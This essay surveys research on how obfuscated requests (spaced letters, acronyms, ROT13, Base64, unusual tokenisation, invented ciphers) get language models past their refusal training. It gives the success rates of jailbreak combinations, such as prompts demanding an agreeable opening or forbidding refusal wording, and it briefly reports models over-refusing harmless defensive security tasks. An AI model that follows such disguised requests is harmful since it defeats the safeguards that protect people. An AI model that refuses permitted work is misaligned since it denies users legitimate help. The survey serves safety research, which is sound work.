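# Why spelled-out, acronym-encoded and enciphered requests can evade refusal in language models

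## What is an obfuscated request, and how does a model read it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, and a current assistant will usually refuse a plain request for help with injuring someone. It sometimes answers the same request if the sender misspells the revealing word, breaks it into letters, hides it in the initials of other words or writes it in a cipher. An obfuscated request is one whose wording has been altered in this way, so that its meaning no longer shows on the surface but can still be recovered. Obfuscation is one way to build a jailbreak, which is any prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. It is puzzling that this works, because the same model does both the reading and the refusing, and if it can decode a request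 well enough to answer it, it would seem to have all it needs to refuse.

The two abilities come from different stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and many codes and spelling games. Safety training comes afterwards. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want, then usually adjust it further towards answers that people prefer. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, in *Adversarial Tokenization*, describe the effect as moving probability away from harmful responses and towards harmless ones. A refusal is therefore learned output like any other, rather than the result of a separate blocking mechanism.

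Many services also use a classifier, a separate model that checks whether a prompt, an answer or the two together should be blocked. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as examples. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a classifier blocked an exchange or the model refused. In April 2026 the programming author Al Sweigart sent several chat assistants a harmless enciphered message asking them to call him Christopher, a test he describes in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026). Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did so. Anthropic's safety filter paused the chat before Claude Opus 4.6 could respond, and Anthropic warned on its help page that encoded strings can trigger the filter.

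### The kinds of disguise

One harmless word is enough to show the main forms.

| Form | Kind | How to get back to "tulip" |
|---|---|---|
| t u l i p | Spaced letters | Close the gaps |
| tul1p | Misspelling with a look-alike character | Read the digit 1 as an i |
| Ten Uncles Like Iced Peaches | Acronym prompt | Join the first letters |
| ghyvc | ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet | Move every letter another 13 places |
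| dHVsaXA= | Base64, a standard way for computers to carry data as ordinary characters | Turn each block of four characters back into up to three |
| "tu" and "lip" | Word cut in two | Join the halves |

ROT13 and Base64 are both ciphers in the broad sense of reversible rules that replace or rearrange letters. In an acronym prompt, a word appears only as the first letters of other words.

Researchers classify these forms differently. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, group digit-for-letter spelling and Base64 as "orthographic" techniques, which change the script or encoding of a text. Giarrusso and colleagues separate look-alike characters from words broken up by spaces or punctuation, and group Base64 with emoji, unusual scripts and languages with little training text. They put requests split into fragments for the model to recombine in a different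 family, because they think these work by overloading the model with a task. They also count paraphrase as obfuscation, which stretches the term, since a paraphrase leaves nothing to decode.

These techniques are older than language models. Spammers replaced letters with digits and put dots inside words to get past keyword filters, and forum users did the same to get around lists of banned words. The filters compared strings of characters, and the human reader did the decoding. People also use ROT13 for harmless purposes, such as hiding puzzle solutions and film endings on internet forums.

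### What the model receives

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The four models that Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* had vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

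A tokenizer tends to keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. In an example from Geh and colleagues, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which would spell the word just as well, but it always applies its merges in the same order, so it always splits the same string the same way. This standard split is called the canonical tokenisation. The number of other possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and in ordinary use the model never receives them.

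Disguising a word changes how it is split into tokens. Tokens in these systems do not span spaces, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*, so "t u l i p" becomes at least five tokens, however the tokenizer would split the intact word. "Ten Uncles Like Iced Peaches" also becomes at least five, but they are tokens for words such as "Uncles" and "Peaches". The enciphered "ghyvc" shares no letters with "tulip". Geh and colleagues found that an unusual split alone, with every character of the request unchanged, can lead some models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

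In some languages, models normally work from small fragments of text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Qwen, a Chinese model family, cuts ordinary text in Bengali, Tamil, Armenian and several other languages almost down to single characters.

### The letters inside a token

To recognize "tulip" from the initials of five other words, a model needs some record of how its tokens are spelled. It isn't given one, so it has to infer spelling from how tokens are used in text.

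In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small network to judge whether a token contains a given letter, using only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model. Guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 84% of the time on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and about 76% of the time on the older GPT-2.

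They then trained their own small models on altered text to find where the information comes from. On normal text the score was 66.7%. It fell to 53.8% when they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which kept the grammar but broke every link between spelling and meaning. So part of the knowledge comes from regularities such as related words sharing a stem. When they instead scrambled the letters at random, which should have left nothing to learn, the score was still 58.2%. The remainder came from the tokenizer. Its merge rules determine which tokens can appear next to each other, and those patterns provide information about the letters where tokens meet.

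Spelling knowledge is uneven within a token too. Hiraoka and Inui asked four models of around seven billion parameters to spell single tokens letter by letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them entirely correctly, and the weakest model 59%. But only the first letter was reliably present in the embeddings, with over 80% accuracy in three of the four models, and accuracy fell for each later position. The model works out the rest of the spelling in its layers, where the later letters became readable after a sharp jump in accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, this jump came a little before the halfway point of the network. An acronym prompt requires only first letters, which are the most reliably present in the embeddings, and this may be part of why models can read such prompts at all.

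### From fragments to a word

A model joins fragments back into words on almost every input. It passes the vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The joining happens mostly in the early layers.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. They split words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and checked at each layer which word in the vocabulary was closest to the vector at the last piece. Around layer 15, the closest word was the original more than 80% of the time, and 93% of the words were matched in at least one layer. For words with typos (two neighbouring letters swapped, or one letter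 dropped or added), the model matched only about 40% at its best layer.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vector of their own for comparison. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the model's internal state at the last fragment into a new prompt, had the model repeat the word, and checked whether it produced the right one. It did in 64% of cases at the best layers, but for 23% of the words it failed at every layer. They conclude that models have an inner lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, though with gaps.

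Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified the steps by which a model reassembles a split word. They ran pairs of split words that differ in one fragment, where the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly. They then copied the output of a single component from the good run into the bad one and measured how strongly the good run's word appeared. In Llama 2 7B, most of the reconstruction happened in the second layer. Attention carries a faint signal about the earlier fragment to the position of the last one, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last fragment to form the word. Copying either component alone, in the setting that isolates it, closed 53% of the gap between the bad run and the good one. Longer words need a few more layers, with the middle fragments passing the signal along, but even words of six fragments took less than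 a fifth of the network. Attention and the feed-forward part played the same roles in all twelve models they tested.

Whether a model recognizes a split word can depend heavily on where the split falls, even when the options look equally harmless to a person. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continued almost exactly as it would after the intact word. Splitting it into "advance" and "d" instead led to continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

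Models cope surprisingly well even with text split into single letters, the extreme case. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text tokenized letter by letter. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 91% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B 79% and OLMo 2 7B 62%, so the more capable models kept more. The models seem to treat such text as badly spelled. A model that has only been pretrained imitates the apparent misspellings and drifts into nonsense, while one further trained as an assistant answers in clean prose. Zheng and colleagues traced this difference to training on instructions and responses as separate turns, which lets a model answer without copying the style of the question.

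Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models that receive only letters form the words internally and use them to answer. Between 51% and 97% of the original tokens became readable inside three such models. When the researchers subtracted the component corresponding to each recovered word, starting in the early layers, the models' accuracy on test questions fell sharply. Subtracting it only in late layers made little difference, which shows that the models had finished using the words by then.

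The recovery score only loosely predicts performance, though. Qwen 2.5 7B had about 54% of its tokens readable on one set of science questions and lost two points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B had 70% readable and lost 36 points. Either the measure misses words that Qwen represents in some other form, or a model can answer questions with fewer readable words than one would expect.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the experiments changed only how the text was split into tokens, not the text itself. Typing "t u l i p" also adds spaces, and typing "tul1p" replaces a letter with a digit, for which the 40% figure on typos is the nearest evidence. It seems safe to say that models often rebuild lightly damaged words internally, but these experiments do not measure how often the largest current models do so.

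### What has to be written out

In an enciphered word such as "ghyvc", every letter has been replaced, so the model must apply a rule to each one before it can join them into the original word. A split word still contains its letters in order, and joining its fragments is routine.

Models from 2023 and 2024 usually could not decode a cipher in one step. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 seven-letter words in all 25 shift ciphers, the family that includes ROT13. GPT-4 scored zero on most of the ciphers when asked for the answer directly, but averaged 32% when asked to write out the decoding one letter at a time. Writing out the steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought, helps because each letter the model produces becomes part of the text it works from next, splitting a long calculation into short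 ones. Reasoning models, common since late 2024, do this unprompted before they answer.

GPT-4 did much better when the hidden word was a common one than when it was a nonsense string, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 70%. It also did unusually well at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps of any shift but is by far the most frequent on the web. GPT-4 decoded the words partly by calculating, partly by relying on familiarity, and partly by guessing a likely word.

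Familiarity also mattered in *CipherBank*, an April 2025 test in which Li, Pei and colleagues gave models three worked examples of an unnamed cipher and then a new message to decode. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered 55% of the ROT13 messages exactly, but under 1% of those in Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is no more complicated a rule. On Atbash, OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered 3% to 7%, depending on the version, and its reasoning model o1 recovered 79%. Written reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sold as an ordinary chat model, reached 75% on Atbash and had the best overall average. Several open models scored close to zero on every cipher, and no model passed 8% on the Vigenère cipher, whose shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword. Scoring required an exact match, so some of the failed answers may still have captured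 the gist.

Those results no longer hold, at least for the standard encodings. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), a Claude model recovered 86 of 87 Base64 messages, and a GPT and a Gemini model recovered all 87. With hexadecimal, another standard encoding, the three models each recovered 53 to 55 of 56 messages. The test shows that current models can decode such text, but not whether they do so before producing any output.

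In the working text that DeepSeek's model displayed to Sweigart, the model decodes his ROT13 message letter by letter (P to C, N to A), and at several points it proposes a whole word and then checks it against the letters. This is close to the mixture of rule-following and guessing that Prabhakar and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's mistakes.

### Inside, in writing, or never

A model may process a disguised word in one of three ways. It may assemble the word internally before producing its first output token, as it does with most artificially split words, many words entered letter by letter, and some typos. It may assemble the word only in writing, as GPT-4 did with most shift ciphers, so that the word exists nowhere in recoverable form until the model has spelled it out. Or it may never assemble the word, because the cipher is too hard or because a badly placed split leads it to an unrelated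 meaning, such as a diet.

The form of the disguise alone does not show which of these happens. GPT-4o failed almost completely at decoding Atbash, while o1 had little trouble with it. Acronym prompts are especially hard to classify without looking inside the model. The initials are easy to extract, but the model still has to join them, and finding out when it does so requires tracing its internal activity.

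When a model decodes the word matters because it normally begins a refusal at the start of its answer. If it has already represented the word internally by then, the word can trigger a refusal. But an ordinary chat model that decodes the word only by writing it out may already be several words into a compliant answer. A reasoning model could spell out the word in its working text and still refuse in its answer, though its safety training may not make it do so. Researchers call the failure mismatched generalisation when a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

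### Counting what happens

A model can respond to an obfuscated harmful request in three ways. It can refuse, answer the request, or misunderstand it and reply to a different question, ask what the string means, or produce nonsense. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, so refusals and misunderstandings both count as failures of the attack.

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Rao and colleagues count any attack that makes the system deviate from the task its developers set, even if the attacker does not get what they wanted. By that definition, some misunderstandings would count as successes. Automated judges are another source of error because they tend to score a reply as harmful merely for not being a refusal. Geh and colleagues therefore chose StrongREJECT, a scoring tool that also grades whether the reply is useful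 for the request.

If refusals and misunderstandings both count as failed attacks, a model can look safer because it understands fewer requests. Suppose a model receives 100 enciphered requests, misreads 25, refuses 60 and answers 15. The attack success rate is 15% of all requests, or 20% of those it understood. A weaker model that misreads 90 and answers the other 10 has an attack success rate of only 10%, even though it refused no requests.

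Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva 7B, a small Italian-English model, and labelled each of the 1,364 resulting conversations with the techniques it used. Of the 139 that involved encoding or obfuscation, 13 succeeded (9.4%). This was the lowest rate among the seven families of technique and not far above the 6.4% for students who used no technique. The tasks included extracting a secret word as well as harmful instructions, and many conversations combined several techniques, so the figure is rough even for this model. The rate also doesn't show how many of the other 126 attempts Minerva refused and how many it failed to decode.

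## Why does safety training not cover text that the model can decode?

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argued that safety training fails in two ways: mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. In the second, the model's tendency to follow instructions or continue a text outweighs its trained tendency to refuse. Base64 was the paper's main example of mismatched generalisation, but the encoded requests that worked best in its tests relied on both failures.

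### The argument from coverage

Pretraining text is varied enough for a large model to learn Base64, but safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. Wei and colleagues thought it unlikely that the safety examples of the time included anything as unusual as a Base64 request. If so, GPT-4 could read such a request and act on it, but nobody had trained it to refuse one.

Developers probably hadn't taught GPT-4 to follow instructions in Base64 either. It learned to follow them in ordinary language, and the skill carried over. So a gap in the safety training data can't be the whole explanation, and refusal must also carry over less well than instruction-following. Wei and colleagues observed this difference but didn't really explain it. Geh and colleagues later attributed it to scale, since pretraining shapes the whole network on a massive amount of text, while safety training is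 a late adjustment on comparatively little. It may also matter that nearly every example in a model's later training trains it to follow instructions, while only some train it to refuse.

Safety training can also cover some kinds of text better than others. Developers had reported that it carries over from one human language to others, but Wei and colleagues took the Base64 results as a warning against relying too much on this. They expected the same failure with undisguised requests that ask for an unusual output format or place a harmful request among several unrelated ones.

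### When the refusal loses

Competing objectives can prevent a refusal even when the request is in plain English and the model has learned to refuse exactly that request. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These objectives are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, for instance by adding a harmless-looking rule about the reply that a normal refusal would break. Instruction training makes the model more likely to obey the rule. Once the reply has opened cooperatively, pretraining makes the model more likely to continue that way, because text rarely reverses itself abruptly.

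Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the rule while keeping the request the same. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests when the prompt demanded an agreeable opening, and 6% when it demanded a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt had rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, answered none with either opening, but the rules against refusal wording raised its rate from 0% to 16%.

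The two failures would need different remedies. Mismatched generalisation is a gap in training data, which more data of the right kind might fill, whereas competing objectives come from what developers optimise. Wei and colleagues pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4. It rewards preferred answers, but it also penalises moving away from the original model and rewards continuing to predict pretraining text well. Under that objective, safety trades off against the other aims no matter how good the safety examples are.

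An encoded request can exploit both failures at once if it also asks for an encoded reply. Safety training probably didn't cover the request's encoding, and an ordinary refusal in English would break the instruction to encode the reply.

### What happened in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests. OpenAI had used 16 of them to evaluate GPT-4, and the other 16 came from Anthropic's attack tests, so the developers already knew about requests like these. The researchers labelled each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer on the right topic, or unclear, which mostly meant that the model had misunderstood. They labelled the replies by hand because many were themselves encoded, often with errors. They did not grade answers for accuracy. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through each disguise to check that the model could read it.

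The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, refused and left unclear. All three models are long out of date.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64 request, Base64 reply | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Base64 request only | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
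| Base64 reply only | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 9 / 91 |
| Look-alike characters | 9 / 84 / 6 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 6 / 91 / 3 |
| ROT13 | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 | 6 / 19 / 75 |
| Sensitive words cut into pieces | 34 / 38 / 28 | 59 / 25 / 16 | 9 / 53 / 38 |

With 32 requests, 3% is a single request. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 requests and Claude answered 12, compared with one and none in plain text. That difference is too large to be chance.

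The simplest version of the coverage argument does not easily explain the results for requests encoded in Base64 alone. GPT-4 and Claude both answered the unicorn question in this form, so they could read it, but GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 harmful requests and Claude refused 31. If neither developer included Base64 in safety training, the models' tendency to refuse mostly carried over to it anyway.

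Most of the effect came from combining the encoded request with an encoded reply, which has at least two possible explanations. In one refusal that Wei and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 wrote out the decoded request in English before declining it. A model that has to reply in Base64 never produces that English text, so it has less to recognize. Wei and colleagues similarly concluded that what the model has partly decoded guides whether it refuses. But the demand for Base64 could also compete with refusal by making the usual words of a refusal unlikely. The test can't separate these explanations because it changes both factors together.

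Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but the numbers hardly support a ranking. On GPT-4, encoding the request produced three answers and encoding the reply produced two. On Claude, the counts were none and one.

Models mostly misunderstood requests in ROT13. When asked about unlicensed guns, one model offered websites for unlicensed fonts. GPT-4 answered or refused only 12 of the 32 ROT13 requests. It answered five of those 12, compared with three of 31 for requests that used only Base64. This is very little data, but it hints that GPT-4's refusals were weaker in ROT13 than its 16% answer rate across all 32 requests suggests.

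GPT-3.5 Turbo is the extreme case. Its responses to 91% of the requests were unclear when both the request and the reply were to be in Base64, and it also failed the unicorn question.

Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with several instructions designed to exploit competing objectives. Their strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests and Claude to answer 81%, and it did about as well on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 97% of these combined requests.

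Training against one kind of jailbreak did not protect Claude against the others. A popular role-play prompt got GPT-4 to answer 75% of requests and Claude to answer none. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude even failed the unicorn question inside that prompt. But it was still vulnerable to Base64, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the tested methods worked.

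All of this evidence about training is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data, so Wei and colleagues had to infer from the models' behavior what the data lacked.

### The same text, split differently

Most cipher tests change several things at once. The input looks unfamiliar, the model has to work to decode it, and the prompt usually includes instructions about the code or the reply. The adversarial tokenisation experiments by Geh and colleagues avoid most of these changes because they alter only how the text is split into tokens. The model has no decoding rule to apply or format instructions to follow, and it routinely joins word fragments.

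They first measured how well models understand text that is split into tokens in nonstandard ways. They gave three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2) 15 multiple-choice questions, each in many random splits at increasing distances from the standard one. Distance is roughly the number of tokens in the new split that the standard split does not contain. Accuracy fell gradually as distance grew, so it dropped little for splits close to the standard one.

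Geh and colleagues then did the same with a harmful request, sampling 16 random splits at each distance and 32 replies to each split. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives high scores only to useful answers. The standard split tended to score lowest. Llama 3's score rose with distance and then fell, while OLMo 2's kept rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the text while OLMo 2 keeps more of it. We would expect the score to rise and then fall if refusal weakens before comprehension does.

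Splitting the same text in a strange way raised the score. If the strange split only made the request harder to read, the score should have fallen from the start, because a confused model doesn't give useful answers. The result therefore separates unfamiliar input from difficult decoding.

Geh and colleagues also searched for splits that make a cooperative opening more likely. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, this raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2. On a second set, Llama 3 went from 0.18 to 0.52. These gains reflect an attacker's ability to search for splits that work, not just the effect of unfamiliarity. Random splits isolate that effect better, although the published curves cover only one harmful request. The method requires feeding tokens directly to the model, so it mainly applies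 to open models.

### Teaching a model a new cipher

Outsiders can only guess what Base64 text a model's safety data contained. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* by inventing a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter has a fixed replacement, and teaching it to models. They then measured how well the models answered ordinary test questions and how often they gave unsafe answers to AdvBench requests, both in the cipher and in plain text.

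The most informative case is Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. At first it scored zero on the enciphered questions and gave no unsafe answers to enciphered requests, because it couldn't decode them. Li and colleagues then trained it on enciphered examples that were all harmless.

| After training on harmless examples only | Plain text | In the cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions correct | 69.7% | 72.7% |
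| School mathematics correct | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 1.7% | 40.3% |

The model learned to work in the cipher about as well as in English. It still refused harmful requests in English, so the training had not simply weakened its refusals overall. But it answered 40% of the harmful requests in the cipher, in which it had been trained only on harmless ones. This is very close to an experimental test of Wei and colleagues' argument, with the researchers controlling the data. The remaining 60% probably includes refusals that carried over to the cipher, but it would also include requests that the model misread.

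Adding harmful examples in the cipher made the model less safe, and at a 20% share it gave unsafe answers to 80% of requests. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rose from 13% in plain text to 74% in the cipher, but its training also included some harmful examples, so this result is weaker evidence about what safety training covers.

Li and colleagues also taught the cipher to two commercial models from 2025 through examples in the prompt, which leaves the model itself and the provider's safeguards unchanged. Unsafe answers rose from 2% to 43% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 0% to 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini lost at most seven points on the ordinary tests. Li and colleagues report a similar trend when all the examples were harmless. The effect also occurred with a method that flips the text instead of substituting letters, which raised Gemini's unsafe answers from 1% to 23% while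 its science score stayed the same.

Another experiment varied how damaged the enciphered text was, using a version of Llama 3 8B that had seen some harmful examples. With 5% of the text deleted, the model got 60% of the science questions right and gave unsafe answers to 64% of harmful requests. With 20% deleted, these rates fell to 5% and 18%, and with 40% deleted they were close to zero. This is what one would expect if a model has to understand a request before it can answer it. But with 20% extra text inserted, the model got only 3% of the science questions right and still gave unsafe answers to 61% of harmful requests. Perhaps the model can still get the gist of a request when the extra text makes an exam question impossible to answer, and the gist is enough to produce a reply that a judge will label unsafe.

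Each of these tests used 100 questions or requests, and all the ciphers worked on characters, so the exact rates matter less than the gap. The main results also do not show whether a model translates the text internally and then fails to refuse, or learns a shallower mapping that has little connection to refusal.

### Unfamiliar form or missing words?

A rival explanation is that safety training ties refusal to particular words. A disguise would then work because it removes those words, and the strangeness of the input would matter little. The paper that introduced XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, called this lexical overfitting. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes it as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning.

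Harmful training examples also contain ordinary wording, and a model can learn to refuse that wording along with the harmful content. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a refusal trigger as what remains of such an example without its openly harmful phrases. In the internal representations of the models studied, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests that they answered.

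Single words affect whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models by adding one irrelevant word associated with harm to the end of requests that the models sometimes answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In one model they studied more closely, refusals rose even on prompts where the model could identify the out-of-place word in a separate chat. They also took harmless requests that the models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful association. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The requests were all in a familiar form, so the effect must come from the words.

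But refusal also depends on meaning. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently and found that refusal mainly followed harm. Vocabulary had a smaller effect, mostly in refusals of harmless requests. The models Kwon tested were small, mostly under four billion parameters. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reaches a similar view from requests by people defending computer systems. Models refused 34% of malware analysis tasks and none of the tasks that involved reading logs. Vocabulary could also explain that difference, but an analysis of which prompt features predicted refusal pointed to similarity in meaning to harmful content more than to keywords. On this view, a word like "exploit" makes refusal more likely by bringing the meaning of the whole request closer to what the model has learned to refuse.

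Some of the evidence on disguises fits both explanations. An unusual split leaves the text unchanged but breaks the telltale word into different tokens, so the result Geh and colleagues found is also what we would expect if refusal depends on those exact tokens. The cut-up words in the 2023 table are ambiguous too. Most of each request stayed in plain English, yet this disguise succeeded 34% of the time with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude, far more often than putting the whole request in look-alike characters or Base64. That could support the word explanation, but the prompt also included a worked example and instructions about the reply, so competing objectives may explain some of the success.

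Two other results do help. GPT-4 and Claude refused about nine in ten requests or more when only the request was in Base64. The telltale words weren't in the input, so refusal can't depend only on seeing them there, though it could still depend on seeing them in the model's own decoded text, as in the refusal that began with a translation. Li and colleagues tested two trained habits unrelated to refusal. In the cipher, Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user's stated opinion against the correct answer in 69% of cases, up from 52% in plain text. It also chose a stereotyped answer in 16% of questions where the evidence supported neither option, up from 2%. GPT-4.1 mini, after training on the cipher, also got worse on both. These questions contain no forbidden words for the cipher to hide. Slightly poorer reading may explain some of the decline, but the increase in stereotyped answers seems too big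 for that to be the main cause.

The coverage explanation therefore looks stronger for full ciphers, where every word changes. The word explanation is more plausible for a plain English request with one misspelt word, because little else about the input is unusual. The two explanations overlap, since a model that has learned to refuse certain words instead of a kind of harm has also generalised too narrowly. A more direct test would encode harmful requests with and without telltale words and compare how far the refusal rate falls for each. If it falls by about the same amount, the encoded form is responsible.

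### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and called this safety-capability parity. They reasoned that each new form of text a model learns to read is another in which it may not refuse harmful requests. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 could follow Base64, "but with fewer safeguards". They guessed that GPT-5 might manage ROT13, which GPT-4 could not follow reliably. Making models larger would not fix this by itself, and could make it worse if developers didn't extend safety training to match.

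They applied the same reasoning to outside checks. A weaker model that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle with encoded text without help. For competing objectives, they suggested the more basic change of building human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. Geh and colleagues later proposed something similar for unusual splits.

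The parity argument is convincing as a case against weak filters, but it is less clear what parity requires of the model itself. A model that does its own refusing is already as capable as the model it protects, yet GPT-4 still answered a third of the requests when both the requests and the replies were in Base64. Equal ability therefore isn't enough. Refusal has to cover the same range of inputs as instruction-following, and the 2023 results don't show how to achieve that. The gap between the two does vary between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet both did well on science and mathematics questions in Li and colleagues' cipher, but Gemini gave unsafe answers more than three times as often. Some difference in how the two companies train or guard their models accounts for this, and Claude could still read the cipher.

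## What happens inside a model when a dangerous word arrives as initials or single letters?

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, internally processed a request for bomb-making instructions. The word "bomb" appeared only as the initials of four unrelated words. Haiku wrote the word out, began to comply, and refused one sentence later. In April, members of the same team traced a version with the word in separate letters, which Haiku refused immediately. The model processed the two disguises very differently, although a person would find them about equally easy to see through.

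### Features and attribution graphs

A model's activity at any one token is a long list of numbers. The neurons behind those numbers are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the same activity in terms of features, which are patterns they can tie to a concept or function. Of the millions of features, only about a hundred are active at a typical token. Some respond to a particular word in the input, and some make a particular word more likely in the output. Features in the middle layers can be more abstract, such as one that responds to many kinds of harmful request. Researchers name a feature mostly by looking at the passages that activate it most.

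Lindsey and colleagues described Haiku with 30 million features, using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The features stand in for the feed-forward parts of the model, giving a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original but only approximates it. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time on a test set that left out the easiest predictions.

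For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which hold whatever activity the features fail to capture. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the explanation is missing. The researchers also copy the original model's attention pattern, which records the positions it read information from, and hold it fixed.

Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the output for a single prompt. If a feature has activity *a* and its connection to a later feature has weight *w*, the arrow between them has strength *a* × *w*. With attention fixed, the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows leading into it. Starting from an output token, a researcher can follow the strongest arrows back to the words of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph, which typically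 removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group related features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a harmless acronym. They gave the 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these activate features for writing "DAG".

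Because a graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. The researchers tested it by turning features up or down in the real model. When they suppressed the features for one of the three words, the features for that word's initial weakened, as the graph predicted. Across many such tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. Predictions across many layers were much less accurate.

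### The plain request

Anthropic trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues treated "I" as the sign of a refusal and traced which features led to it. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features that mark the text as a user's request to an assistant, activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusal. This group makes the model more likely to begin its response with "I".

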